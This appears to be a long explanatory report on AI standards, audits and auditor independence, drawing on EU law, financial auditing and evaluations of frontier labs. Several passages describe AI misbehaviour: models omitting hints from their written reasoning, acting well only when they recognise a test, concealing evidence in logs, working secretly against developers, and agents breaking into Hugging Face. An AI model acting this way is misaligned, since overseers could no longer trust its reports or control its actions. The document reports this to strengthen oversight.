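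EN 18286 sets out what a company's quality system should contain, including governance, documentation and control of an AI system throughout its life. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers the organisation and not the correctness of any particular output, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything". The other harmonised standards were still in development in October 2026. Until they are ready, most providers have no official standard for assessing their own systems, and the Act still doesn't require them to hire an outside assessor.

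The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Council of the European Union (2026) approved on 29 June 2026, postponed the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) give the late standards as one reason.

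The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore advises companies not to count on another extension. It adds that high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date will generally be covered by the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities face extra requirements. This gives companies a reason to release systems before that date and then avoid significant changes to them.

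Standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models used in chatbots, are further behind. By October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any. Companies can follow its code of practice, but this doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

### The implants that nobody tested

The case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, shows the danger of checking a company's quality system without checking its products. PIP had approval to use a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years it filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. Its notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, visited PIP eight times in about ten years and announced every visit, so PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or examine the purchase records, which might have shown that PIP was buying too little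 of the approved gel.

French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of an unusually high number of ruptures. By then roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* that, under the law at the time, notified bodies had to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records only if there were signs that a device might not comply. In 2021 a Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent. EU law now requires notified bodies to visit device makers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples.

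An AI company could deceive a certifier in a similar way, by showing it test records for one model while giving customers a cheaper one. Even without fraud, the records may be for a version the company has since replaced. A certifier could reduce both risks by checking a random sample of outputs from the system customers use for errors. This would be like testing implants from a hospital's shelves instead of samples supplied by the manufacturer.

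PIP's conduct was extreme, and a quality system can help an honest company find its own mistakes. But the AI Act doesn't require outside checks before sale for most of its listed high-risk uses, so a dishonest provider could sell a system for one of those uses without having to deceive an inspector.

### Who sits on the committee

Large companies can influence a standard before anyone has to follow it. They can afford to send experts to years of meetings and would save money if the committee chose requirements they already met. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated work on AI standards. The group wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

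The Commission replied that it had no official statistics on whom the experts represented. It cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. The questionnaire may understate industry's share, because a consultant with large technology companies as clients might count as independent. The committee's online platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert.

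The number of experts also doesn't show how much time each can spend on the work. The Commission funds some groups' participation through operating grants, which average €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation. These grants cover standards work on every subject, while a large company can assign several people to AI alone.

People also disagree about how much of the standards process the public should be able to see. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that this doesn't apply to drafts or minutes, because a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal lists it. It also argues that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. People can therefore see the final requirements but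 may not be able to find out who argued for them. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### A standing board for audit standards

Even a fair committee may produce a standard that is out of date by the time it is published. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that fixed standards for auditing AI can do harm, because they become outdated quickly and many groups are writing inconsistent ones. They propose a permanent board to keep the standards up to date.

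Fixed standards can become outdated for four reasons. First, developers keep changing their systems. Within about a year, for example, ChatGPT got a new underlying model and the ability to handle images. Second, larger models can develop abilities that nobody predicted. Third, people find new uses for existing models. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT linked many runs of a language model to carry out plans with several steps, a use OpenAI had not anticipated when it evaluated GPT-3.5. Fourth, other technology can change a model's risks. A model that poses no biological risk today might pose a risk when better tools for designing organisms are available.

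When reducing bias is expensive, a company has an incentive to allow as much as a standard permits. A published test can also leak into training data, as some benchmarks have.

The proposed board would include auditors, companies, regulators and members of the public, who would agree on general principles and a minimum set of rules, then issue guidance as new cases arose. Working groups would handle fields such as medicine and policing. The board would set standards for how to carry out and report an audit, while lawmakers would decide what AI companies may do. For example, an auditor could establish whether a company had trained its model on copyrighted books, but legislators and courts would decide whether that was allowed.

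Manheim and colleagues compare this with the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets American accounting rules and gives guidance on new problems, and with the American workplace safety regulator OSHA, which publishes letters explaining how its rules apply to unusual cases. But a permanent board can be slow. FASB took up lease accounting in 2006 and issued the new standard in 2016. FASB's example supports interim guidance more than the hope that a board could rewrite whole standards as quickly as AI changes.

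Some standards also go out of date more slowly than others. A requirement to keep records of every test could remain useful for decades, while a test of whether a model can break into computers might be obsolete within a year. An AI board could therefore concentrate on the tests and leave record-keeping requirements to ordinary committees.

The rules for financial audits also show why authority matters. Until 2002, American accountants largely wrote the rules for auditing listed companies through their professional association. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to take over. Only two of its five members may be accountants, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its standards. The standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which issued ISAE 3000, have legal force only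 where a country adopts them.

No AI body has comparable authority. The closest so far is the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, the research laboratory Transluce and other evaluators launched in late 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. An evaluator can cite it when negotiating with a developer, but can't force the developer to agree. Like the accountants before 2002, the forum's members are writing rules for their own work, but the accountants were protecting a profitable business, while many of these evaluators are non-profits trying to get better access.

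Manheim and colleagues admit that setting up a board wouldn't by itself prevent companies from capturing it. They hope that open meetings would at least make a lack of progress visible, which would be an improvement on the closed drafting of the European standards. A board that could change its rules quickly would also give lobbyists more chances to influence them.

### The case for consensus

The European committee's slowness had some benefits. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. If the committee had met its original deadline with those drafts, the Commission might have had to reject them, or providers might have received a presumption of conformity for following poor standards.

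Companies also know things that regulators don't, such as where a product usually fails and which tests are practical. The Commission argues that writing these standards takes industry expertise and that companies will be their main users. It can write its own specifications instead, but in February it had no plans to do so. Companies are also more likely to be able to follow a standard they helped write, and it saves them from dealing with 27 national versions.

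Other groups have also had some influence. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that an organisation for small businesses chairs the working group responsible for EN 18286, and that ANEC's experts contributed to the standard from the beginning. This shows that these groups had access to the drafting, but not how often their proposals were adopted.

Standards depend on agreement, so they are harder to write for some subjects than for others. Lenders and consumer groups are unlikely to agree on how many wrong loan refusals are acceptable, and an elected legislature is probably better placed to decide that. But the two groups might agree on how a lender should count wrong refusals, including how it draws the sample, who rechecks the cases and what it publishes. With such a standard, a certifier could confirm a lender's error rate, and a regulator could set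 a limit on it.

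## Audits: from records to a signed opinion

If a lender reports that 2% of its automated refusals were wrong, outsiders need a way to check that figure. Investors have the same problem with a company's accounts, so financial auditors test managers' statements against records and outside evidence. Much of this procedure would work for AI decisions too, as long as someone kept the records. Some AI developers have begun to let outsiders examine their internal work, but each company still negotiates what those outsiders may see and publish.

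### How an auditor examines accounts

When managers prepare a company's accounts, they make *assertions* that the sales took place, that the company owns the stock it lists, that it has left out no debts, and that the amounts are right. The auditor has to find out whether these assertions are accurate enough for readers to rely on.

The auditor starts by setting *materiality*, the size of error that would change a reader's decisions. A common rule of thumb is 5% of profit before tax, so she might choose $1 million for a company with a profit of $20 million. A $3,000 mistake in the travel budget would be too small to matter, but a bribe of the same size might matter because it would be illegal and would cast doubt on the managers' honesty.

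She then works out where a material error is most likely. Auditors often use this formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. Audit risk is the product of the three. Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and puts inherent risk at 50% and control risk at 40%. Her tests can then have a 25% chance of missing the error. If she finds that the company's checks don't work, control risk rises to 100% and her tests can have only a 10% chance of missing the error, so she has to do more of them. The percentages are judgements, and many firms use "high", "medium" and "low" instead.

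An auditor might test a control by checking some large payments for the second signature that the company requires. She tests the figures by comparing a sample of recorded sales with delivery notes and bank receipts, which can expose invented sales. She also traces delivery notes to the matching sales in the accounts, which can expose omissions. She checks the most important facts with sources outside the company, for example by asking its bank to confirm the balance directly. She also questions the managers, but their answers alone aren't enough evidence.

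Finally, she uses the errors in her samples to estimate the total error, asks the managers to correct what she found, and signs one of four opinions. An *unmodified* opinion means that the accounts are fair in all material respects. A *qualified* opinion means that they are fair except for a stated problem. An *adverse* opinion means that the accounts as a whole are misleading. In a *disclaimer*, she declines to give an opinion because she couldn't get enough evidence.

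All this work is meant to give *reasonable assurance*. For *limited assurance*, the auditor mostly asks questions and checks whether the figures fit together, investigating further only if something looks odd. She then concludes only that nothing came to her attention to suggest that the accounts were materially wrong, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for the stronger opinion.

The assurance level describes how sure the auditor is, not how well the company did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an auditor could in principle be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

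### Auditing a lender's refusals

Suppose a lender's software refused 40,000 applicants in 2028, and the lender states that every automated refusal used the applicant's own data and the published criteria. The auditor first needs criteria she can test, such as "repayments would exceed 40% of income". If the criteria are as vague as "insufficient financial health", she should turn down the job until the lender publishes something more exact.

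She would check that the list of 40,000 is complete by taking refusal letters and complaints and looking for each one in the lender's records. A computer can compare the identity number on every application with the one on the credit file that the software used, so this test doesn't need a sample. But the numbers can match even when the file is wrong, for instance because a credit bureau has merged the records of two people with the same name. To find such cases, she would take a random sample, get the files directly from the bureau, and contact the applicants about anything doubtful.

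If the software follows written rules, the auditor can recalculate all 40,000 refusals. If it uses a machine-learning model, she needs a saved copy of the model to rerun old applications with one input changed. If changing only the postcode turns some refusals into approvals, the model was using the postcode, and the lender's statement is false unless the postcode is among the published criteria. If no decision changes, that is weaker evidence for the lender, because another input, such as where the applicant shops, may carry much the same information as the postcode.

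Materiality is harder to set here than in an audit of accounts, where the auditor can use 5% of profit. The auditor must ask who will rely on her opinion and what would change their minds. A regulator might tolerate errors in 0.5% of refusals, affecting 200 people, if they were scattered at random, but not if all 200 people belonged to the same ethnic group. A single refusal under a secret rule might also be material if it showed that someone at the lender had added the rule deliberately.

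For a 0.5% limit and the risk figures above, she would need 277 randomly chosen refusals without an error if the lender's own checks work fairly well, and 460 if they don't work at all. Her opinion would depend on what she found:

| Opinion | Possible finding |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | A few scattered errors, well below the limit |
| Qualified | The software used another person's credit file in 300 refusals, all through one data supplier |
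| Adverse | The model used postcodes, an unpublished criterion, in most refusals |
| Disclaimer | The lender had deleted the inputs for ten months of the year |

The lender wrote "every", but the auditor can only confirm the statement "in all material respects". Even if the auditor gives an unmodified opinion, close to 200 people could still have been refused because of someone else's data. The opinion also wouldn't show that the criteria were lawful, the point on which the South African grant agency lost in the High Court.

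### The records behind an output

A sale leaves invoices, delivery notes and bank entries in the files of at least two companies, whereas an AI system's decision may leave nothing but the decision unless somebody has set up the software to record more. For each output, an auditor would want:

- the exact version of the model and its settings, because a developer can change a model without changing its name;
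- the inputs as they were at the time, such as the bank statement and the credit file;
- the instructions, including any standing ones that the organisation gave the model and the applicant never saw;
- the tool calls, meaning every search, database query or program that the system ran, with the results it got back;
- any changes or approvals by people, with names and times.

Without the tool results, for example, she couldn't tell whether a language model misread the right credit file or received the wrong one. The reliable provenance Lovén calls for consists largely of keeping lists like this.

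Even with complete records, a rerun may not give the original answer, because a language model's output is usually partly random. The auditor can therefore run the same application 100 times. If the model refuses it 60 times and approves it 40 times, the applicant's result depended largely on luck, which a single rerun would not have shown.

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems, including most that assess people's creditworthiness, to log events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, but the Act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. For those systems, the logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified it.

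The Act also lets companies delete logs fairly soon. The provider of a high-risk system and the organisation using it must keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other laws say otherwise. Banks may have to keep logs longer under financial-services law. If no longer period applied, an auditor who began work on the 2028 refusals in January 2029 could find that the lender had lawfully deleted all its logs from before July. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an auditor could still read how a system was supposed to work years after the logs of what it did had been deleted.

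Keeping everything for years is risky because the logs would contain people's bank statements, and data-protection law discourages storing personal data longer than necessary. One compromise would be to keep the full record of every refusal until the applicant can no longer challenge it, and keep a random sample for longer under tighter security.

Logs are also useful only if nobody can change them undetected. The worry used to be mainly about dishonest staff, but in October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. It argued that companies should protect their tools for recording AI activity as carefully as their critical security systems. One common protection gives each log entry a *hash*, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous hash. If someone alters an old entry, its hash and all later ones no longer match. Someone who controls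 the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the company should regularly give the latest one to an outsider. Hashes still can't reveal events that the software never logged.

### Provenance formats and their gaps

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published PROV, a general format for provenance records. It describes things ("entities"), the processes that use or make them ("activities"), and whoever is responsible ("agents"). For example, a loan refusal letter would be an entity, and the scoring run that generated it would be an activity. The run would use two other entities, a bank statement and a particular version of a model, and the lender would be the responsible agent. An auditor could follow these links from the letter back to the statement.

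PROV is a vocabulary, so it doesn't require anyone to keep records, and it has no built-in way to prove that a record is true. Its categories are also very general. Two lenders could both use it correctly but describe their models, instructions and human edits so differently that an auditor would need separate software for each.

C2PA is a newer format from a coalition whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. It attaches a signed record to a file, such as a photograph or a PDF, listing how someone made and edited it and whether they used AI. The signature covers a hash of the content, so software can detect later changes. However, anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, and many websites strip it from uploads, so a missing record proves nothing. A valid signature shows who vouched for the file, but the signer could have been mistaken or lying. C2PA also suits finished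 files better than database rows, which is where most automated decisions, such as loan approvals, end up.

### The model's own explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a lender could store this text with each refusal. But the text can leave out what determined the answer, so it isn't a reliable record of the decision. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

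Newer models aren't necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that someone reading it is less likely to notice misbehaviour. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warns that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has done so, then behave well only for the test. It argues that outside evaluators therefore need *white-box access*, meaning access to the model's internal workings as well as its answers.

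The AI system's written reasoning is still useful as a lead. If it mentions an applicant's neighbourhood, the auditor knows to test whether neighbourhood affected the decision. But reasoning that mentions only income and debt is weak evidence that neighbourhood played no part, about as weak as a manager's assurance that everything was in order. In both cases, rerunning the application with a different neighbourhood gives better evidence.

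### Four assurance levels for AI developers

The lender's auditor would check a statement about a set of outputs. Brundage and colleagues instead consider whether the companies that develop the most advanced models make true claims about safety and security. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor has more access and relies less on what the company tells her.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
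|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Can query several versions of one system, with its filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Well-hidden abilities, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across the company | Problems in areas she didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
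| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data, decisions and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus the computing hardware and surprise inspections | Completely new ways of cheating |

At AAL-1, the auditor could conclude that three weeks of tests had produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions wouldn't call this an audit.

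At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model she examined is the one customers use. The second check would also have exposed the French implant maker PIP. She could then conclude that the company had reported those tests honestly and followed its own release procedure for that model.

An AAL-3 auditor would track how the company used its computing power and could therefore conclude that it had not secretly trained any model above an agreed size.

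AAL-4 uses methods borrowed from arms control. Several independent teams would inspect the hardware and try to defeat the monitoring, so that even a rival government could rely on the result. The proposal mentions a possible safety agreement between the United States and China as one use.

The proposal recommends AAL-1 for all developers of frontier models, meaning those less than about a year behind the best, and AAL-2 soon for the leaders. In January 2026 its authors considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are very uncertain. Some of them also work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably be among the auditors.

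Their best argument for examining whole companies is that an auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the risk. She may test the famous chatbot while the company's staff use a more powerful internal version with fewer restrictions. The company may also change a filter or connect a new tool the week after she leaves. They therefore want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. This is less of a problem for a financial opinion, because it covers a year that is already over. The lender's audit would be similar, since a new model in 2029 couldn't make the opinion on the 2028 refusals wrong.

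### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has tested deep access more than any other outside group. In 2025, when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of AI sabotage, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed important employees. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave it access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developer then approved which non-public facts METR could use in the public version.

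Companies have accepted some unfavourable results. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that a staff survey had too few people and badly framed questions. In accounting terms, this is closer to a disclaimer than to an adverse opinion, because METR was judging the support for the conclusion rather than whether it was true. METR's staff have also tried to defeat the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks on this at Anthropic, and a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks on it at OpenAI. They found new weaknesses in both companies' systems, and METR published the results in March and October.

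METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to extracts from METR's report in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided test scores of unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff surveys, internal documents and about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

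METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and, with considerable uncertainty, attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Infobae reports that METR put AI's share at about 80%. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the assessment.

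The access changed the result. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times, and METR's estimate from test scores was 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. METR also compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and found that the public one understated how much Anthropic's research was accelerating, which someone with access only to public models could hardly have shown.

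But Anthropic redacted much of METR's roughly 100-page report, including the analysis of possible obstacles, so readers can't check much of it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

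McCandlish's argument is plausible, but a company could use it to justify removing almost any evidence that its research was going quickly, and here the company decided what to remove. Secrecy is normal in financial audits too. Shareholders never see the auditor's working papers, but in the United States a public inspector can. Brundage and colleagues similarly want company boards, and sometimes regulators, to receive the full version of an AI audit. Mowshowitz, who praised Anthropic for allowing the assessment but wanted fewer redactions, suggests that Congress should demand the full report.

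METR has somewhat stronger publication rights under a separate arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, during the assessment of its research speed. Six METR employees work as *embedded assessors*, with company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic can't veto findings on risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can object to them in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have weaker rights; SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest of three tiers, needs approval to publish.

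Security specialists disagreed about how much this would achieve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it exactly the type of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs welcomed the step but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because keeping up with the internal documents would take most of their time. He wants the number of assessors to grow as the models become more capable.

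### OpenAI's four agreements

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit later examined the incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. An auditor who uses AI to read an AI system's logs therefore also needs to check a sample of the AI's work.

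OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. On 16 November 2026 it announced longer assessments by four organisations. It promised them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems (announcement quoted at length in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
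|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
| Goodfire | Analysing models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a planned test of its monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
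| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's tests of how models behave after training | Can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's stated reason, which is that public reports by independent assessors can show people more clearly how AI companies manage risks. OpenAI also hopes the assessors will find failures it hasn't anticipated. It says the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September.

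In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz says the terms of the agreements don't fulfil that pledge, though he considers the four organisations good choices and the work valuable. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work for OpenAI. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let the company decide so much of what the assessors examine, or set different terms for each of them.

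An auditor can work with a narrow scope if she states it plainly. METR's assessment covers a single training run, but METR can set its own priorities within that run, and readers will know that the findings don't extend to other runs. It is worse if the company picks the evidence within the scope, because the auditor then can't tell whether the people she interviewed are typical. Financial auditors choose their own samples for that reason.

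Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months and write two public reports. They will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that it hasn't happened in internal use, and that it would be detectable in the models' reasoning. Like a manager's assertions about accounts, each claim could turn out to be false. The reports must also list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

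OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an *attestation*. This protects OpenAI from having one employee's mistake or gossip published as fact, but it also lets the company hold back an employee's true and damaging account if no document supports it.

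If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Financial auditing is stricter. Auditors ask managers to confirm in writing that they have prepared the accounts properly and given the auditors all the relevant information. If the managers refuse, international auditing standards require the auditors to disclaim an opinion on the accounts as a whole.

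## Keeping auditors independent: payment, licences and inspection

An auditor with full access may still write a lenient report if a harsh one would lose her the client. A company normally chooses and pays the firm that audits its accounts, and AI developers mostly choose their outside evaluators too. An evaluator who takes no money may still need the developer's permission to return. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan on what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." The best test of a remedy involved factory pollution in India.

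### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to get a yearly environmental audit. The auditors visit three times a year, sample the waste water and chimney gases, and send their readings to the state regulator. Normally the factory chooses and pays its auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which factories neither chose nor paid their auditors.

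The old system had sensible safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, let each team audit at most 15 plants a year, and barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years running. It could also strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

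The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random half of them, the researchers changed the rules in 2009 and 2010:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
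- In the second year, pay depended on how well the readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also re-checked some plants still under the old rules, without having warned the auditors that they might. For dust in chimney gas, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. The auditors had also put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found 19%. Across all pollutants, about 85% of the auditors' readings were within the limits, compared with 56% of the engineers'.

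The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants that hadn't hired it, so better auditors don't explain the change. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, where 39% of the auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

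About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants improved most. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme readings. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants.

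### How far the result carries over

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they can't say how much each one contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Re-checks do little to deter lenient auditing if plants can keep rewarding lenient auditors with more work, and random assignment doesn't help if the fee won't cover the sampling. A higher fee alone wouldn't stop an auditor from also taking a bribe.

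A made-up example shows how payment and inspection affect the penalty needed to deter a soft report. Suppose an AI audit firm earns a profit of $200,000 a year from a client it expects to keep for five more years, and a harsh report has a 50% chance of losing the client. The harsh report then costs the firm $500,000 on average. If a soft report has only a 2% chance of being discovered, the penalty has to exceed $25 million to deter the firm. If inspectors re-check 20% of audits and always spot a soft report, the penalty only has to exceed $2.5 million. If the client has no say in who audits it, a harsh report costs the firm nothing, so even a small penalty might work.

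Re-checking was fairly easy in Gujarat because a second team could take the same reading days later with the same type of instrument. An audit of a lender's automated refusals would be similar, since another team could draw its own sample of files. But two auditors might honestly disagree about whether a company is managing the risk of an AI catastrophe well.

Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms that could do much the same job at hundreds of similar plants. By contrast, a handful of companies make the most advanced AI models, and the few groups able to evaluate them have different specialities, so a random draw could send experts in biological weapons to test a model for deception. The Gujarat fund was research money, so the experiment doesn't show whether an industry would keep paying for auditors it can't choose.

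### Andersen and the rating agencies

The evidence from finance covers a longer period but doesn't include an experiment. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the Enron account.

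Clients then left Andersen, and it stopped auditing public companies in 2002. Its collapse should have frightened other auditors, but it also left only four very large firms. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that governments have since avoided destroying another large firm because the market is so concentrated. Scholl's example is FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, whose accountants were fined just $745,000.

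Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If one agency wouldn't give the top rating, the bank could try another agency that might.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that suggest business interests affected credit ratings. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than its more business-minded ratings team, and that the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business to lose.

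Scholl points out that the credit rating agencies had government certification, as licensed AI auditors would. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, instead blame the agencies' failures on a lack of formal oversight and on their protection from liability for mistakes. Both accounts can be right, because official approval gave investors a reason to rely on the ratings, but officials weren't checking whether the ratings were any good. Licensing AI auditors without inspecting their work could therefore be worse than not licensing them.

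### Inspecting the auditors

Besides setting American audit standards, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors review a selection of each firm's audits and publish the number in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report these rates for the largest firms:

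| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

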